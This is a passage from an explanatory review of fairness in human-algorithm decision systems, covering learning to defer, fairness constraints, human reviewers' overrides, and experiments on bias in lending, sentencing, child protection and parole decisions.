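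In another version, they reversed 30% of the reviewer's decisions about defendants of below-average age. This made the reviewer less accurate overall than the algorithm, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, because the system referred older defendants to the reviewer more often than younger ones. These results show what the method can do when a reviewer's strengths and weaknesses follow a stable pattern, but not that real reviewers have such a pattern.

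### Two fair parts that make an unfair whole

Checking the algorithm and the reviewer separately and then combining them is simpler than optimising them together, but it can fail. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) gives a small example with four equally likely people, two in each group, who all deserve approval.

| | Algorithm | Reviewer | Most accurate division of cases |
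|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first person | Approves | Refuses | Approved by the algorithm |
| Group A, second person | Refuses | Approves | Approved by the reviewer |
| Group B, first person | Approves | Approves | Approved by either |
| Group B, second person | Refuses | Refuses | Refused by either |

The algorithm and the reviewer each approve one of the two deserving people in each group, so each satisfies equal opportunity exactly and is right half the time. The most accurate division of decisions gives the first person in group A to the algorithm and the second to the reviewer. The system is then right about three of the four people, but it approves 100% of group A and 50% of group B. This gap arises because the reviewer can correct the algorithm's mistake in group A but makes the same mistake as the algorithm in group B.

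Dividing the cases differently between the human and the algorithm doesn't help. Group B's approval rate is 50% whichever of them decides, so a fair system can approve only 50% of group A, which brings accuracy back down to 50%.

The designer can do better by changing the algorithm too. Suppose it approved everybody except the second person in group A. On its own, this algorithm would approve 50% of group A and 100% of group B, which violates equal opportunity. But if the reviewer decides about the one person it would refuse, the system approves all four. An auditor who looked only at the algorithm would reject this version, although it leads to a perfect system, and accept the earlier one, which leads to an unfair system.

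Real errors don't follow such a neat pattern, but a milder form of the problem arises whenever a reviewer corrects a larger share of the algorithm's wrongful refusals in one group than in the other.

### How a constraint changes who decides

Charusaie and Samadi also derive the form of the best system under a constraint, by generalising a classic result about statistical tests. Demographic parity is the simplest case. For each applicant, the system can refuse, approve or pass the case to the reviewer. Without a constraint, it picks the option most likely to be right. With the constraint, it first adjusts each option's probability of being right. It subtracts a penalty for approval in the group that has too many approvals, and adds a bonus for approval in the other group. If the two groups are equally large, the penalty and the bonus are the same size. For passing the case to the reviewer,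 the system multiplies the penalty or bonus by the chance that she will approve.

Suppose the bank from the first section, which approves more of group A than of group B, sets the penalty at 0.10. An applicant has a 58% chance of repaying. The reviewer decides correctly for 60% of such applicants, although she approves only 30% of them.

| Option | Score without a constraint | Score in group A | Score in group B |
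|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm refuses | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Algorithm approves | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Reviewer decides | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Without the fairness constraint, the reviewer would decide this applicant's case. With it, she still decides for an applicant in group A, but the algorithm approves one in group B. So the constraint affects who makes the decision as well as how many people the system approves. The best division of cases between the reviewer and the algorithm depends on both how often she approves people and how often she is right. Equal opportunity counts only approvals of people who would repay, so the designer has to estimate how often she approves those people.

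The example also shows why the designer can't train the algorithm first and add the reviewer later. When the algorithm has to choose between approving and refusing, it now requires a 55% chance of repayment in group A and 45% in group B, instead of 50% in both. How far these cut-offs must move depends on the reviewer's decisions, because her approvals count towards the same approval rates.

Charusaie and Samadi tried their method on the COMPAS data, with predictions from people who had read short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants. The method achieved smaller violations of demographic parity than two earlier methods, but was not necessarily more accurate when larger violations were allowed. They also tested it on predicting income from American census data, with a simulated reviewer whose predictions were correct for 85% of white people and 60% of others. The system kept violations of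 equalised odds within the chosen limit on new data, and a looser limit allowed higher accuracy.

### When the reviewer has limited time

Limiting how many cases a reviewer handles can make it hard to compute the best way to divide cases between the reviewer and the algorithm. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and a reviewer with time for 100 of them. She is more accurate than the algorithm on three types of applicant.

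| Type | Applicants | Extra correct decisions if she takes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 |

A deterministic rule treats applicants with the same features alike, so the reviewer gets either all the applicants of a type or none of them. She adds the most per case on type 1, but taking that type gains only 30 in total, because neither of the other types fits into the 40 places left. Types 2 and 3 together fill her places exactly and gain 40. Comparing all the combinations is easy with three types, but 40 types have more than a trillion combinations.

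This is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag of limited size. Charusaie and Samadi use it to prove that finding the best deterministic rule under such a limit is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

The difficulty disappears if the rule can use chance. The reviewer takes all applicants of type 1, and each applicant of type 2 has a four in five chance of reaching her. On average this fills her time and gains 30 + 16 = 46 correct decisions, more than any deterministic rule. The designer can find such a rule by ranking the types by gain per case, filling the reviewer's time in that order, and randomising the type that only partly fits. Randomising also helps when there are fairness constraints, because the problem becomes a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve efficiently.

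Despite the hardness result, Charusaie and Samadi describe a fast method that comes within 1/n of the best result for a given set of n past cases. They object to such methods because a good division of past cases may not carry over to new ones. A drawback of randomising is that two applicants with identical files, despite having the same chance of reaching the reviewer, may get different loan decisions because of the draw.

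### More than one reviewer

Most lenders and courts have several reviewers with different strengths. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) train an algorithm together with a second component that decides how much weight each opinion gets. For each case, this component assigns a weight to every reviewer and to the algorithm, and the weighted opinions determine the decision. One version designed for fairness counts each group's errors equally in training, regardless of the group's size. Another minimises the error of whichever group has the higher error. Both aim at similar accuracy for each group, which differs from equal opportunity.

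The test used about 25,000 Twitter posts, some of them offensive. A language model had labelled about 36% of the posts as African-American English. Of the 20 simulated reviewers, 15 were less accurate on those posts and five were less accurate on the remaining posts.

| | Accuracy, African-American English | Accuracy, other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 96% | 86% |
| Joint training, no fairness requirement | 97% | 89% |
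| Joint training, worst-off group first | 97% | 98% |

Putting the worst-off group first nearly closed the gap without lowering accuracy for the other group. This probably worked because some of the reviewers were good at judging the posts that the algorithm got wrong. But an existing method for assigning tasks to online workers, which treated the finished algorithm as one more worker, was more accurate overall (96%) than joint training without a fairness requirement (92%).

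### Whether every group can gain

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies when a human and an algorithm together make smaller errors than either alone. The model covers deferral and humans who mix the algorithm's advice with their own view, as long as the combined error on each type of case lies between the human's and the algorithm's. In the paper's example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease in two equally common types of patient. The figures are average errors, in grades.

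| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second type | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

On average, the combination beats both the doctor and the algorithm, and it nearly removes the gap between the two types. But patients of the second type are better off with the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that some such conflict is unavoidable. If every type gained compared with the doctor alone, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and mixing in the doctor's opinion could then never improve on the algorithm.

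They summarise this as at least one group doing worse than before, which is stronger than what they prove. Suppose the system sends every patient of the first type to the algorithm and every patient of the second type to the doctor. The errors are then 0.20 and 0.35, so the first type does better than before and the second does the same. The result also concerns types of case, which need not match social groups. If men and women each included both types in equal numbers, both sexes would do better.

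Combining a human and an algorithm can also widen the gap in error between types. In another of their examples, the largest gap is 0.80 for the human and 0.83 for the algorithm, but 0.84 for the two together. They give a condition that rules this out. If the human is better on the type where the combined error is highest and the algorithm is better on the type where it is lowest, or vice versa, the combined gap can't exceed the larger of the two original gaps. The doctor's case meets this condition. The combined error is highest for the second type, where it is at most the algorithm's 0.80, and lowest for the first type, where it is at least the algorithm's 0.20, so the gap is at most 0.60.

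### Recent work

Most work in this field does not focus on fairness. For example, the method in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) has no explicit fairness constraint. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues say in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (2026) that researchers have largely studied fairness and deferral separately.

One system trains a separate model for each group of patients. For each image, another component sets how much weight each model gets and determines whether to involve a clinician. The system requires data on patients' groups during training but not afterwards, which helps hospitals that don't record this information. On several sets of medical images, it achieved better trade-offs between accuracy, equality and clinicians' workload than methods that address only fairness or only deferral to clinicians.

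A fairness constraint on final decisions can miss unequal treatment in how those decisions are made. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider a lender that withholds the algorithm's prediction from its loan officers whenever it is too uncertain. Applicants from groups with thin credit histories would more often be assessed without a prediction, wait longer for a decision and depend on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They prefer showing officers every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones, but they don't know whether this leads to better decisions.

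Their argument is a legal analysis of hypothetical cases, and it concerns a simple uncertainty rule rather than full learning to defer. But the same thing can happen under joint optimisation, since the approval rates in the constraint don't reflect who made each decision or how long it took. A designer could also require that an equal share of each group reach the reviewer. It is unclear whether applicants would want this, because many people in the study of Kim's loan application asked for more human involvement.

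### The data that training needs

To train such a system, a designer needs the person's features, their group, the reviewer's decision and the true outcome for each past case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains why organisations rarely have all four. In online fraud detection, analysts may review only about 5% of purchases, usually the hardest ones, so their decisions are a poor guide to how they would handle the other 95%. The problem grows with several reviewers, since some methods need every reviewer's opinion on every case.

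True outcomes are also missing, at least for the people a bank refused, so the bank can't count its mistakes. Running the system doesn't supply the missing data, because the reviewer decides only the cases that the system passes on. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) learns from just these cases while the system is running, and allows for experts with limited time. But it learns only when to defer and leaves the algorithm's own answers fixed, so it doesn't fully optimise the human and the algorithm together.

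Leitão and colleagues also warn that joint training can make the algorithm useless on the cases it passes to a human reviewer, because the training doesn't penalise its mistakes on them. The algorithm then can't advise the reviewer on those cases or take over if she is ill.

### Three assumptions

Joint optimisation assumes that everyone concerned has agreed on one constraint. The designer chooses a criterion and a value for δ, and the optimisation finds the best system for that choice. A reviewer who cares about predictive parity has no reason to regard the best system under demographic parity as fair. Predictive parity also doesn't fit directly into Charusaie and Samadi's method, which needs constraints that are simple averages over cases. It divides by the number of people approved, which depends on the system's decisions.

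The method also assumes that the designer can predict the reviewer's decisions. She may be inconsistent, but her chance of approving a given type of applicant has to stay about the same as in the training data. Mou and colleagues relax this assumption with a system that keeps updating its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy from her recent decisions.

Finally, the reviewer's decisions must not change when the algorithm does. Madras and colleagues treat the reviewer as a fixed black box, so M stays the same in their formulas whatever h and r the designer chooses. But a new h may change the advice she sees, and a new r changes which cases she gets. In an experiment in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), people's accuracy depended on which cases they were given. In the four-person example, the system is perfect only if the reviewer still approves the second person in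 group A, as she did before the algorithm changed. If she now rejects that person, the system approves 50% of group A and 100% of group B.

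## How reviewers' judgements upset the joint optimum

The assumption that the reviewer's decisions don't depend on the algorithm is especially doubtful when she can overrule it, because she may do so in response to its results. If she also has her own idea of what is fair, her overrides can violate the fairness constraint the designer built in.

### Eighteen more approvals

Suppose the bank from the first section lets a reviewer change its algorithm's decisions. The algorithm meets equalised odds, but the reviewer sees that it approved 56 people in group A and 38 in group B, and she finds this unfair. She therefore approves 18 of the 62 people it refused in group B, picking them at random because she can't tell who would repay. Only 6 of the 62 would repay, so on average she adds about 2 repayers and 16 non-repayers.

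| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 56 | 38 | 56 |
| Approval rate among repayers | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Approval rate among non-repayers | 20% | 20% | 43% |
| Share of approvals that are repaid | 86% | 63% | 46% |

The final decisions meet the reviewer's criterion, demographic parity, but violate the designer's. The share of wrong decisions also rises from 20% to about 27%. Better information about applicants would reduce the damage but not remove the conflict. Even if the reviewer could pick out all 6 repayers, she would have to approve 12 non-repayers to reach 56 approvals, and the approval rate among group B's non-repayers would be 37%.

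Her override may come from a mistaken belief or from a value, and the gap of 18 approvals looks the same in either case. If she thinks the gap proves that the algorithm makes more mistakes about group B, the designer can show her the error rates, and she may change her mind. If she thinks both groups have an equal claim to credit, the error rates can only show her how acting on that view would affect accuracy.

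Random overrides also lead to more defaults, on average, than her goal requires. A designer who had accepted demographic parity from the start could have set a lower cut-off for group B and approved the 18 refused applicants most likely to repay.

### Why retraining may not help

The designer could use the reviewer's overrides to retrain the algorithm to compensate for them. She approved 29% of the people it refused in group B, so the designer might make the algorithm stricter there. Suppose the new version approves 18 repayers and 2 non-repayers in group B. If the reviewer again approves 29% of the refusals, the system will approve about 31% of group B's non-repayers, which is closer to the 20% in group A.

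But she was reacting to the gap in approvals, which the stricter algorithm has doubled from 18 to 36. If she closes the gap as before, she approves 36 of the 80 people refused, again at random. The system then approves 47% of group B's non-repayers, more than before the retraining.

No version of the algorithm can restore equalised odds while the reviewer keeps equalising approval rates between groups. Her overrides guarantee demographic parity in the final decisions, and when base rates differ, only a system with no predictive value can meet both criteria. Retraining is more likely to work if she tolerates some gap in approval rates, or if her overrides don't depend on how many people the algorithm approves in each group.

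Repeatedly redesigning an algorithm can fall short even when everyone wants the same thing. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study people who choose which decisions to hand over to an algorithm. In one example, a designer notices that people use a flight-booking agent only for personal trips, and retrains it to do better on those. The retraining may change when people use the agent, which leads to another round of retraining.

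Greenwood and colleagues show that the process settles on a local optimum, so a quite different design might still be better, though the result often performed well in their simulations. The users and the designer in this model share one measure of success and have no fairness constraint, so their problem is easier than that of a bank whose reviewer and designer disagree about fairness.

### Reviewers who only want to be right

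A reviewer can upset a fairness constraint without having any view about fairness. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 3 units and a default costs it 7, so lending is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 70%. The reviewer sees each applicant's group and the algorithm's decision. Among the people the algorithm approves, 86% would repay in group A and 63% in group B. She makes the bank the most money by following the algorithm's approvals in group A and overruling them all in group B. Together, she and the algorithm then approve 80% of the applicants who would repay in group A and none in group B.

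Equalised odds itself creates this incentive. It makes an approval equally strong evidence in both groups, so the difference in base rates carries over to the people approved.

Morgan and Pass (2017), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, prove a general version. If the algorithm approximately satisfies equalised odds, ignoring group membership is nearly optimal for every combination of reviewer options and goals only when base rates are nearly equal or the data allow perfect prediction. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues about risk scores has the same two exceptions.

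The theorem shows only that some goals give the reviewer a reason to treat the groups differently. If lending paid above 50%, for example, she would follow the algorithm in both groups.

### Hiding group membership from the algorithm

Removing group membership from an algorithm's data to prevent bias may fail to reduce disparities in the final decisions, and may even increase them, if the human decision-maker is biased. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show this in a formal model.

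In a made-up example, 60% of group A applicants with a certain file repay, compared with 56% in group B. An algorithm that ignores group predicts 58% for both. The reviewer wrongly believes that group A applicants with this file are 20 percentage points more likely to repay than group B applicants with the same file. She therefore adds 10 points for an applicant from group A and subtracts 10 for one from group B, which gives 68% and 48%. With a cut-off of 50%, she refuses the applicant from group B.

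If the algorithm uses group membership, it predicts 60% and 56%. A reviewer who accepts that these figures already take group into account relies on them instead of her exaggerated belief, so she has no reason to adjust them and approves both applicants. In a lab experiment, Gillis and colleagues likewise found that predictions using gender-specific information reduced the average gender gap in people's decisions, although they tested only one prediction task.

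Whether the remedy works depends on how the reviewer responds. If she still subtracts 10 points from the group-specific prediction, she puts the group B applicant at 46% and refuses her anyway. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that a designer often can't know such reactions in advance. The public may also object to the remedy, since Nyarko and colleagues found a preference for sex-blind tools.

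### Following the algorithm for one group only

Ge and colleagues look for recommendations that can't make decisions less fair, whichever ones the reviewer follows. Their main criterion is equal opportunity. Suppose that a reviewer working alone approves 80% of repayers in group A and 60% in group B, a gap of 20 points. The bank considers two algorithms, one that approves 90% of repayers in each group and one that approves 70% in each.

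| Whom she follows the algorithm for | Gap with the 90% algorithm | Gap with the 70% algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 points | 20 points |
| Group A only | 30 points | 10 points |
| Group B only | 10 points | 10 points |
| Everybody | 0 points | 0 points |

The 90% algorithm increases the gap if she follows it only for group A. The 70% algorithm can't increase it, so Ge and colleagues would call it compliance-robustly fair. They prove that an algorithm has this property exactly when it meets these conditions:

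- On its own, it has no larger a gap than the reviewer does on her own.
- For every type of applicant in the worse-off group, it recommends approval at least as often as she would.
- For every type in the better-off group, it recommends approval at most as often as she would.

The guarantee can have a drawback, as the 70% algorithm would refuse some repayers in group A whom the reviewer would have approved. If she already treats both groups equally, the only robust algorithm is one that repeats her decisions, since any change she adopts for just one group could create a gap.

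Ge and colleagues also show that sometimes no algorithm can be robust, fair on its own and more accurate than the reviewer. For example, if her decisions are already as accurate as possible but treat the groups unequally, any algorithm that treats the groups equally must be less accurate than she is. They conclude that it may be better to drop the requirement that the algorithm be fair on its own. The four-person example in the previous section supports this conclusion, because an algorithm that looked unfair in isolation produced a perfect system there.

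Ge and colleagues tested these ideas on criminal sentencing in Virginia. In 2002, the state introduced a tool to help judges identify people convicted of felonies who were unlikely to reoffend and could stay out of prison. The researchers used records of 22,433 sentencing decisions to estimate how judges decided before the tool and when they followed it afterwards. They then simulated other tools for 170 judges. They estimated that the real tool had made nearly every judge less accurate and less fair.

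| Simulated tool | Judges who became less fair |
|---|---|
| Most accurate | 54% |
| Most accurate among tools that are fair on their own | 14% |
| Compliance-robustly fair | 2 of 170, by a negligible amount |

The tool that was fair on its own improved both accuracy and fairness on average, but 27% of judges became less accurate with it. The judges whose fairness fell most resembled a judge who follows the 90% algorithm only for group A. When a tool was more lenient than they were, they followed it more often for white defendants than for Black ones.

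The simulations assume that judges would follow a new tool in the same cases as the old one. The robustness guarantee doesn't need this assumption, but it covers only reviewers who choose between their usual decision and the algorithm's, or average the two. It doesn't cover the reviewer who approved 18 more people. She disliked the algorithm's totals, so she made approvals that neither she nor the algorithm would otherwise have made.

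### When different preferences help

A reviewer and an algorithm don't always make worse decisions together when their preferences differ. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar et al., 2025) studies algorithms that shortlist options for a person who makes the final choice. In the paper's example, Alice chooses among three routes. Route 1 is best for her, followed by routes 2 and 3, but 10% of the time she mistakes route 2 for the best.

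An algorithm that uses her true ranking to shortlist two routes offers routes 1 and 2, and she still chooses wrongly 10% of the time. If the algorithm wrongly ranks route 3 above route 2, it offers routes 1 and 3. She never confuses these two, so she always picks the best route. The algorithm's mistake helps by removing route 2, which she sometimes picks over route 1.

This works only if the algorithm's own mistakes aren't too serious. If the algorithm left out route 1, Alice could never choose that route. One algorithm may also have to serve people with different preferences. Song and colleagues prove that the algorithm with the highest total benefit uses no randomness. But in some cases, only a randomized algorithm makes every type of user better off than they would be choosing alone.

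These results measure success by the user's own preferences. That makes sense for Alice because she is the one who travels, but a loan reviewer's choices affect other people. By the reviewer's standard, 56 approvals in each group is an improvement, but the designer and some applicants can still object to it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Some reviewers share the designer's goals but still misuse the algorithm's advice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study correlation neglect, the error of treating two pieces of information as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence.

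Suppose an applicant from group B has a good payment record, and such records are four times as common among repayers as among non-repayers. Her odds of repayment are 4 × 30/70, a probability of 63%. The algorithm approves her because of this record. A reviewer who has already counted the record but treats the approval as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets a probability of 87%. The correct figure is still 63%, because the approval adds no information beyond the record.

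Amin and colleagues divide the effect of advice into two parts. One is how much the algorithm's information could improve the reviewer's decisions if she used it perfectly, given what she already knows. The other is a penalty for using it badly. Advice makes her decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the possible improvement. For the applicant with the good record, the possible improvement is zero, so misusing the advice can only make her decisions worse.

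How much the reviewer's and the algorithm's information overlap determines who should decide as the algorithm improves.

| Overlap | Best decision-maker, from a weak algorithm to a strong one |
|---|---|
| Low | Reviewer with the algorithm, then algorithm alone |
| Intermediate | Reviewer alone, then reviewer with the algorithm, then algorithm alone |
| High | Reviewer alone, then algorithm alone |

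The algorithm always ends up ahead because the model assumes that reviewers never learn to use it better. There is some evidence that people do have trouble using algorithms well. Ge and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists did not make better diagnoses on average when they could consult an AI, although the AI was substantially more accurate than they were. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the radiologists were incorrectly combining the AI's predictions with their own information.

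Amin and colleagues don't consider fairness between groups, but double counting can affect it. Suppose the algorithm approves exactly the people with good payment records, and the reviewer lends only when she puts the chance of repayment above 70%. If she reasons correctly, she refuses everyone in group B, which violates equalised odds. If she counts the record twice, she puts approved applicants' chance of repayment at 96% in group A and 87% in group B, so she follows the algorithm in both groups and equalised odds holds. Her error makes the bank lose money on group B, but correcting it would violate equalised odds again.

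### Child protection workers with a risk score

A large field experiment found better results from human discretion. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied a child protection agency in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The score mainly summarised the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the current allegation, which the workers could see.

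The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomly chose which households' scores would be available to workers. Workers could ignore the scores, but their notes show they looked at them in at least 73% of cases. To measure harm independently of the agency's decisions, the researchers used hospital records to build an index of six types of visit associated with maltreatment.

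Children whose scores were available later had 0.05 standard deviations less harm on this index (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions with injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, although this result is less certain (p = 0.068). The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, but the researchers had not specified this test in advance.

When workers had the score, they seem to have chosen better within each level of risk, rather than investigating more families or more children with high scores. Children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm later, and the agency found injuries in about 11% of the cases they did investigate, compared with 6% without the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that workers focused more on who had custody and how the family's circumstances had changed.

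Differences between groups also appeared to shrink. Among children with below-average risk scores, workers without the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, while workers with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income fell by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

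The agency could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They assumed that the algorithm would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share that the workers investigated, and compared these choices with the workers' choices in the group without scores. Where the algorithm and the workers agreed, the researchers used the children's actual outcomes. Where only the workers investigated, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favours the algorithm. Where only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation.

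Under realistic assumptions about these benefits, workers with the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since the comparison favours the algorithm, the workers probably did better than the algorithm would have alone, though this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be.

The estimates for equity in investigations require fewer assumptions because they depend only on which children the algorithm would have selected. Used alone, the algorithm would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than workers did without the score. Gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smaller when workers used the score than they would have been under the algorithm alone, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

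Equal investigation rates amount to demographic parity. Checking equalised odds would require comparing investigation rates among children who would otherwise have come to harm, but an investigation may prevent the harm that would identify them. The score also predicted foster care and wasn't optimised under a fairness constraint. The experiment therefore shows that discretion can improve on following a risk score, but it doesn't test whether discretion preserves a fairness criterion that a designer has built into a score.

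The conditions were favourable too. Workers knew that the score left out the current allegation, so they could tell which of their own information was new. They had only minutes for each case, and the score saved them from piecing together a long family history, although they may have risked double counting because nearly all the data behind it were already available to them. They also decided in teams, which may have helped.

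### Which overrides preserve a criterion

In the child protection trial, workers' choices improved most for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, the groups that initially suffered the most harm. Whether overrides bring decisions closer to a fairness criterion or further from it depends partly on which groups benefit from the improvements.

The bank's algorithm refuses 12 repayers in group A and 6 in group B. Suppose the reviewer has interviewed the applicants and can identify half of these repayers in each group. If she approves them, the system approves 90% of repayers in both groups. Approval rates among non-repayers stay at 20%, so equalised odds still holds and accuracy improves.

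If the reviewer knows group A better and finds 6 wrongly refused repayers there but none in group B, the approval rates for repayers become 90% in group A and 80% in group B. Her overrides are all correct, but they make the system less fair by the designer's criterion.

The reviewer's knowledge can also correct a violation of equal opportunity. Suppose the algorithm approved 80% of repayers in group A but only 70% in group B, where it wrongly refused 9 people. If she identifies and approves 3 of them, group B's rate rises to 80% and equal opportunity holds.

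In all these cases, the reviewer corrects mistakes about individual applicants. The reviewer who approved 18 more people, however, objected to the totals. Interviews could help her choose better among the refused applicants, but she and the designer would still disagree about how many to approve.

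## Attempts to bring people's decisions and the criteria together

Someone who wants a reviewer's decisions to meet the designer's criterion can show her different information, train her to decide differently, or let people like her help choose the criterion. Any of these might correct an error or change her values. It might also produce only compliance, where she follows the criterion while someone instructs or pays her to but doesn't accept it.

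### Showing reviewers an algorithm's bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 Americans decide whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. The researchers gave both races and both sexes the same histories and the same base rate of reoffending, so the usual conflict between fairness criteria did not arise.

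Each participant decided some cases alone, some with advice from a fictitious AI, and some with advice plus a chart. The chart supposedly showed how strongly the AI discriminated between ethnic groups and which facts about the candidates contributed. The advice was right exactly half the time for each race and sex, and a random number generator produced the charts, so neither could help anyone judge a candidate.

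Daish and colleagues measured racial bias as the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. On average, this gap was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with advice, and 11.1 with advice and the chart. Overall accuracy stayed near 60%. Participants found the task harder to use with the chart, rating its ease of use at 65.2 out of 100, compared with 75.8 when deciding alone. Daish and colleagues conclude that participants deliberately tried to moderate the AI's bias.

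The chart showed random numbers, so a real effect would be surprising, and the smaller gap may instead reflect the number of cases. Participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and an average absolute gap shrinks as the number of cases grows, even if nobody's bias changes.

### What chance alone would produce

Suppose a participant has no racial bias and is right 60% of the time. In the 8-case condition, she judges four Black and four white candidates. She will be equally accurate for both races 28% of the time. She will show a gap of 25 points 44% of the time, 50 points 21% of the time, 75 points 6% of the time and 100 points 1% of the time. Her average gap is therefore

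0.44 × 25 + 0.21 × 50 + 0.06 × 75 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 27 points.

For n candidates of each race, a good approximation is

average gap ≈ 0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n),

which gives roughly 28, 20 and 14 points for the three conditions. The table shows the exact values.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates of each race | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
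| Gap in accuracy between the sexes | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from an unbiased person | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Usability rating | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

An unbiased person would thus seem to become 13 points fairer between the first condition and the last. With 48 participants, a drop of that size would usually be statistically significant. Some observed gaps are a little below the chance figure, which is not surprising, since someone who always follows the advice, or who grants everyone parole, is right half the time for both races and shows no gap.

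Daish and colleagues anticipated this problem and ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment. They report that the different numbers of cases did not add significant variability, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They may have simulated signed gaps, which average zero for unbiased people regardless of the number of cases. The experiment used absolute gaps because pilot studies suggested that opposite biases would otherwise cancel out.

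*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common summaries of the differences between groups are too high on average because they include differences due to chance, especially when some groups are small. It recommends estimating the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance explains. The same approach works here with squared gaps. The averages and spreads that Daish and colleagues report imply mean squared racial gaps of about 1,195, 426 and 219, while chance alone would produce 1,200, 600 and 300. This measure shows no sign of racial bias even when people decided alone, so there was no detectable bias for the chart to reduce. However, with eight cases per person, a real bias of 15 points could easily have gone undetected.

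Another result seems to favour the chart, but its lowest figure probably depends on how the researchers averaged individual percentages. Among the candidates whom a participant refused parole, the average share who reoffended rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. Half of the candidates in every condition reoffended, so people who are right more than half the time must, taken together, refuse more reoffenders than non-reoffenders. Reoffenders must therefore make up more than 50% of all refusals combined. Counting people who refused nobody as zero, for example, would lower the average, and more people would refuse nobody with 8 cases than with 32.

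The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the chart corrected an error, changed a value or led people to comply. Giving participants the same number of cases in each condition would have avoided the problem. Audits of algorithms face the same problem. In an example from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), a test with a fixed limit of 10 points finds a violation in roughly half of the random splits of the same data, because one group is small. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) proposes that auditors weigh this uncertainty before deciding whether to correct an algorithm, monitor it or collect more data.

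### When people know the algorithm is biased

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 350 Americans predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time. Participants judged ten applicants before learning about the algorithm's bias and the same number afterwards. In each set of ten, the algorithm predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

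For some participants the algorithm used the applicant's gender, and for others it used the applicant's university, which could reveal gender because some universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw explanations of how much each fact had counted. Between the two rounds, all participants learned that the algorithm had failed the 80 percent rule, and some in the university group also learned which universities were associated with women.

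Explanations alone made people's decisions less equal, because participants accepted fewer women. When the algorithm used gender, explanations helped people notice the unfairness, but people still followed its predictions more. Learning about the bias did not make decisions significantly more or less equal unless people also had explanations. With both, decisions became more equal if the algorithm used universities, but accuracy fell by about 1%. Even then, decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people who had received neither.

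Participants who followed the algorithm may not have been making an error. Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders to real loan records so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time, to simulate biased historical data. Measured against those records, the explanations made people more accurate. Participants were mistaken only if they should have distrusted the records, and the message about bias did not explain how the records had been produced. One participant assumed that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

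The message also told people that decision-makers should follow the 80 percent rule, which a clearer format such as natural frequencies would not do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people following an instruction.

### Training people to equalise their decisions

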